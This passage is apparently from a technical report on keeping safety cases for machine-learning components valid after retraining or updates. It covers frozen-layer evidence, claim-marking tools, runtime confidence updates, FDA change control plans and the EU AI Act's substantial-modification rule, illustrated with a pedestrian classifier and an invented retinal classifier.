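- A detected pedestrian who vanishes or jumps across the scene between frames points to an error.
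- A 30 mph sign on a British motorway is probably a false detection.

Monitors cover only the conditions developers thought of. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that shifts in complex inputs such as images are hard to detect, and that many factors can change together in open environments.

After a trigger, the developers may be able to restrict where the system operates and narrow the safety case to match, instead of retraining. But Picardi and colleagues found no guidance on when to do this rather than collect new data or divide a class into labeled subclasses.

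Some changes may never trigger a reassessment. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists recalibrated sensors, firmware updates and new groups of users among the changes that can undermine a safety claim without an obvious failure. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that suppliers of large language models can update them without notice, so developers who build on these models may not know there is a change to assess.

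### Whether frozen layers keep their evidence

Transfer assurance would save the most work if evidence about the frozen layers remained valid. Picardi and colleagues suggest that new assurance work on "frozen" parts of a network may be unnecessary, but they do not test this. However, the retrained layers can use the same features differently.

Suppose the frozen layers of a pedestrian classifier calculate two features, a and b, and the last layer combines them into a score. The classifier reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. For one test image, a is 0.8 and b is 0.9. The developers have proved that changes in brightness can shift a by at most 0.1 and b by at most 0.8. They then retrain only the last layer:

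| | Base network | Modified network |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.0a + 0.1b − 0.5 | 0.5a + 1.0b − 0.5 |
| Score for the original image | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Largest possible drop from brightness | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Lowest possible score | 0.21 | −0.05 |

The proof about a and b still holds because the layers that calculate them have not changed. It also shows that no allowed change in brightness can hide the pedestrian from the base network, but it does not show this for the modified network, which relies mainly on the less stable feature. The modified network gives the original image a higher score, so it would appear to have improved in an ordinary test.

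Freezing layers therefore preserves some kinds of evidence and not others:

| Evidence | After retraining only the later layers |
|---|---|
| Training records for the frozen layers | Hold, if a comparison confirms that every stored value is the same |
| Proved bounds on the frozen layers' outputs | Hold for the same inputs, but the developers must recalculate the rest of the proof |
| Accuracy, results for each class, calibration | Lapse |
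| System tests that depend on the answers | Repeat |
| Safety requirements and label audits for the original data | Hold, whether or not the developers froze any layers |

The comparison in the first row needs to include both the weights and any running averages the network stores of the values that pass through a layer. These averages can keep changing during training even when the weights are frozen.

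Labeling and auditing images probably takes people much longer than rerunning a test program, and the last row of the table shows that this work doesn't have to be repeated even if the developers retrain every layer. Freezing layers may therefore save less assurance work than Picardi and colleagues hope. Freezing also limits what retraining for robustness can achieve. If small disturbances cause large shifts in the frozen features, retraining can only make the later layers rely less on those features.

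Picardi and colleagues wrote that they did not yet "have a strategy for partial assurance of incrementally learnt models" and planned to develop one by extending AMLAS.

### Marking claims after a change

Some later methods automate part of the impact analysis. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, describe a tool that gives each part of a safety case one of three marks after a change:

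- **Reuse:** the claim or evidence still holds.
- **Revise:** it no longer holds.
- **Recheck:** the tool cannot tell.

The tool first works down through the safety case from the main claim, updating each claim to refer to the new design and checking whether each step of the argument is still complete. It then works back up, marking the evidence and giving each claim the worst mark among the parts that support it, where "revise" is worse than "recheck".

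Murphy and colleagues tried the tool on a family of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients. The family had 20 versions with different optional features. The main claim was that a pump stops delivering the drug as soon as an alarm goes off. The researchers added a feature that lets users set the infusion rate and extended the display to include past infusions, which brought the family to 25 versions.

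The evidence for an alarm about excessive dose rates was an exhaustive computer check of the pump's possible states. The tool marked this evidence as reusable for existing pumps without a display, as needing a recheck for existing pumps with one, and as needing revision for pumps with the new feature. It also found a new alarm that the argument did not cover. A manufacturer could use these marks to release the update for some pumps while it rechecked the others.

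Murphy and colleagues wrote this partial safety case themselves to demonstrate the tool, and they call for trials with engineers in industry. The pumps contain no neural network. Their design is a state diagram, so an engineer can identify the eight states and 41 transitions that the update added. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so without a way to compare the old and new versions, the tool would mark all the evidence about that network "recheck".

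Some methods from earlier sections could provide such comparisons. If every new weight stays within the ranges of an interval network, the old proof is marked "reuse". If the retrained detector misses too many pedestrians on the old test images, the claim about missed pedestrians is marked "revise". Murphy and colleagues mention a 2022 method by Cârlan and colleagues for machine learning components, but it works with only one argument template.

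*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. It also proposes estimating the cost of new evidence for each claim, so that developers can weigh it against the claim's importance for safety when deciding what to redo first. The paper's example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store, slows down above one radiation level and halts above a higher one.

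Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before the robot enters service. When results from one of their two verification tools change, a plug-in rebuilds the matching part of the safety case. Engineers still have to link the other tool's results by hand, and the sorting of claims after an update has been proposed but not built. The researchers also cite a survey that found existing change impact analyses overly pessimistic. Such an analysis would, for example, mark everything about a retrained network "recheck".

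### Updating confidence during operation

A safety case can also become weaker or stronger while the network stays the same. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, describe a way to measure this. They give each claim three numbers that add up to 1, which they calculate from r successes and s failures:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

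disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Herd and colleagues use the example of a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then raise the uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data.

In use, a monitor groups the camera images into windows of ten. An image counts as a failure if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. A window with one failure has a belief of 0.75 and a disbelief of 0.083. Adding that window's nine successes and one failure to the original test counts would lower the claim's belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9555. The method therefore adds an immediate penalty that moves some of the belief to disbelief. If the penalty moved a share equal to the window's disbelief, the claim's belief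 would drop to about 0.88.

Herd and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator. When the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them, the belief fell at once and recovered slowly. In a scene without failures, it rose. A short scene at night provided too little evidence to remove much of the uncertainty.

The monitor could detect which cones the detector had missed because the simulator provided the right answers. A real car would need another source for these, such as a second sensor. The monitor also counts an image without cones as a success, so confidence in the detector would rise on an empty road. Herd and colleagues assume that the windows are independent, which is doubtful because one hidden group of cones can affect several windows in a row. They plan to relax this assumption.

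The counts also apply only to one version of the network. If the developers retrained the detector and kept the old belief, they would be using thousands of successes by the base network to support a claim about the modified one. After retraining, they would have to start again with new test results.

| Method | What it does after a change | What the researchers tried it on |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer assurance (Picardi and colleagues) | Experts choose which assurance work to repeat | Short written examples |
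| Marking tool (Murphy and colleagues) | Marks claims reuse, recheck or revise | Infusion pumps without a neural network |
| Continuous assurance (Abeywickrama and colleagues) | Sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain | Inspection robot, but only the stage before any change |
| Confidence updates (Herd and colleagues) | Raises or lowers confidence in a claim | Cone detector in a simulator, with the network unchanged |

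None of these trials retrained a neural network and then checked which parts of its safety case had survived.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

In the United States, medical device manufacturers normally need to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a December 2022 law, they can instead include a *predetermined change control plan* in an application. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, they can make the changes it describes without applying again for each one.

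The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

| Part | What the manufacturer provides |
|---|---|
| Description of Modifications | The specific changes it plans and the performance it expects from each |
| Modification Protocol | The methods for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with pass marks set in advance |
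| Impact Assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and ways to reduce the risks |

The FDA's August 2025 edition of the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The December 2024 edition divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. It also has a section on traceability between the planned changes and the protocol, so an auditor should be able to start from any planned change and find its data, training method, tests and release steps.

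A manufacturer can record a change and release it if the change is in the Description of Modifications and the developers followed the protocol, including meeting its pass marks. Otherwise, the manufacturer will probably need a new application. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell, but deciding not to release a planned change does not count as a departure.

The law also limits gradual decline over many updates. Many devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already authorized. If the older device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version from before the planned changes, unless the FDA has cleared a later version in a new application. Trial-and-error traces have no such fixed reference point, because each version only has to improve on the one before.

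The guidance covers both devices that retrain automatically and devices that engineers update by hand, whereas the draft aviation standard covers only frozen models. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

Little information is available on how many manufacturers use these plans. In the 2024 edition, the FDA mentions "strong interest" in them and notes that most applications with a plan have involved machine learning, but it gives no total. It recommends that each device's public summary describe the plan, so researchers could count plans from those summaries.

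### One diagnostic classifier under both schemes

In this invented example, a classifier checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. It outputs "disease" or "no disease", and a doctor reviews every photograph before deciding whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The manufacturer wants to retrain the classifier to handle blurred photographs, then add an uncertainty score.

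**Retraining under transfer assurance.** The safety case assumes that at most 5% of photographs are blurred, so a monitor measures their sharpness. After several new clinics join, the share rises to 12%, which triggers the monitor. Asking clinics to retake blurred photographs would not help patients whose cataracts cause the blur, so the developers decide to retrain the network. They keep the safety requirements and the label audits for the old photographs, add records for the new ones, and repeat the tests. If they froze the early layers, they would have to decide themselves which evidence about those layers is still valid, because there is no agreed method for this.

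**Retraining under a change plan.** The manufacturer described this retraining and the pass marks in the table in its original application. The FDA recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites, so the manufacturer tests the classifier on patients from other clinics. All patients in the first, second and fourth rows have the disease.

| Measure | Pass mark | Base network | Retrained network |
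|---|---|---|---|
| Disease found in 1,000 clear photographs | At least 92% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Disease found in 500 blurred photographs | At least 85% | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Healthy patients correctly classified | At least 85% | 88.0% | 87.0% |
| New errors in the 1,000 clear photographs | At most 2% | Not applicable | 2.4% |

The retrained network meets the first three limits but fails the fourth. It misses the disease in 24 clear photographs that the base network classified correctly, and corrects only 14 of the base network's misses. The manufacturer cannot release the retrained network under the plan, and cannot raise the limit to 2.5% after seeing the result, because that would change the plan. The manufacturer can retrain the network again, but testing repeatedly on the same photographs would weaken the evidence, so the plan should limit the number of attempts or require new test data.

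Without the fourth row, the network would have passed, so a change plan is only as good as its pass marks.

**Adding the uncertainty score.** The manufacturer uses an external wrapper, so the network's accuracy results still apply. Under transfer assurance, the developers would collect evidence for the wrapper and go back to the hazard analysis, because a doctor might trust a score that is wrong. Under the FDA's rules, much depends on how people use the score:

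| Use of the score | Effect on the intended use | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer stores it to study errors, and doctors never see it | None | Record the change; a new application is probably unnecessary |
| The doctor sees it next to the answer and still reviews every photograph | Probably none, but the doctor may review some photographs less carefully | Could go into the plan, with tests of the score and of how doctors use it |
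| The device skips the doctor's review when it is confident that there is no disease | The device now makes a decision that the doctor used to make | New application |

Suppose the device is confident that 6,000 of 10,000 patients have no disease, but 12 of the 6,000 have it. If doctors would have found the disease in nine of those 12, skipping their review means that the device and doctors together miss the disease in nine more patients, even though the network makes no new errors.

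The robustness retraining is the better candidate for a plan because the device keeps its purpose and the manufacturer can set measurable limits in advance. The uncertainty score can also go into a plan if it only informs the doctor, but using it to replace the doctor's review probably changes the intended use. These are judgments about an invented device, and the manufacturer of a real one can ask the FDA before applying.

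In transfer assurance, experts decide after a trigger which old evidence still holds. Under a change plan, developers instead set the tests in advance and run them on the whole modified device, so nobody has to work out what frozen layers contribute. Developers could combine the two schemes by using monitors to decide when to make a planned change.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

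The European Union's AI Act has a similar test. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a *substantial modification*. This is a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not plan in the original assessment, and that affects either the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or the purpose for which it was assessed. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider defined and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

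Changes to the retinal classifier would probably be treated similarly in Europe. Retraining that the manufacturer had planned and documented in the original assessment would not be a substantial modification, but an unplanned change that allowed the device to be used without a doctor's review probably would be. The manufacturer would also have to follow the rules on changes in European medical device law.

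As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems take effect on August 2, 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers need to check which version of the Act is in force before relying on either set of dates.
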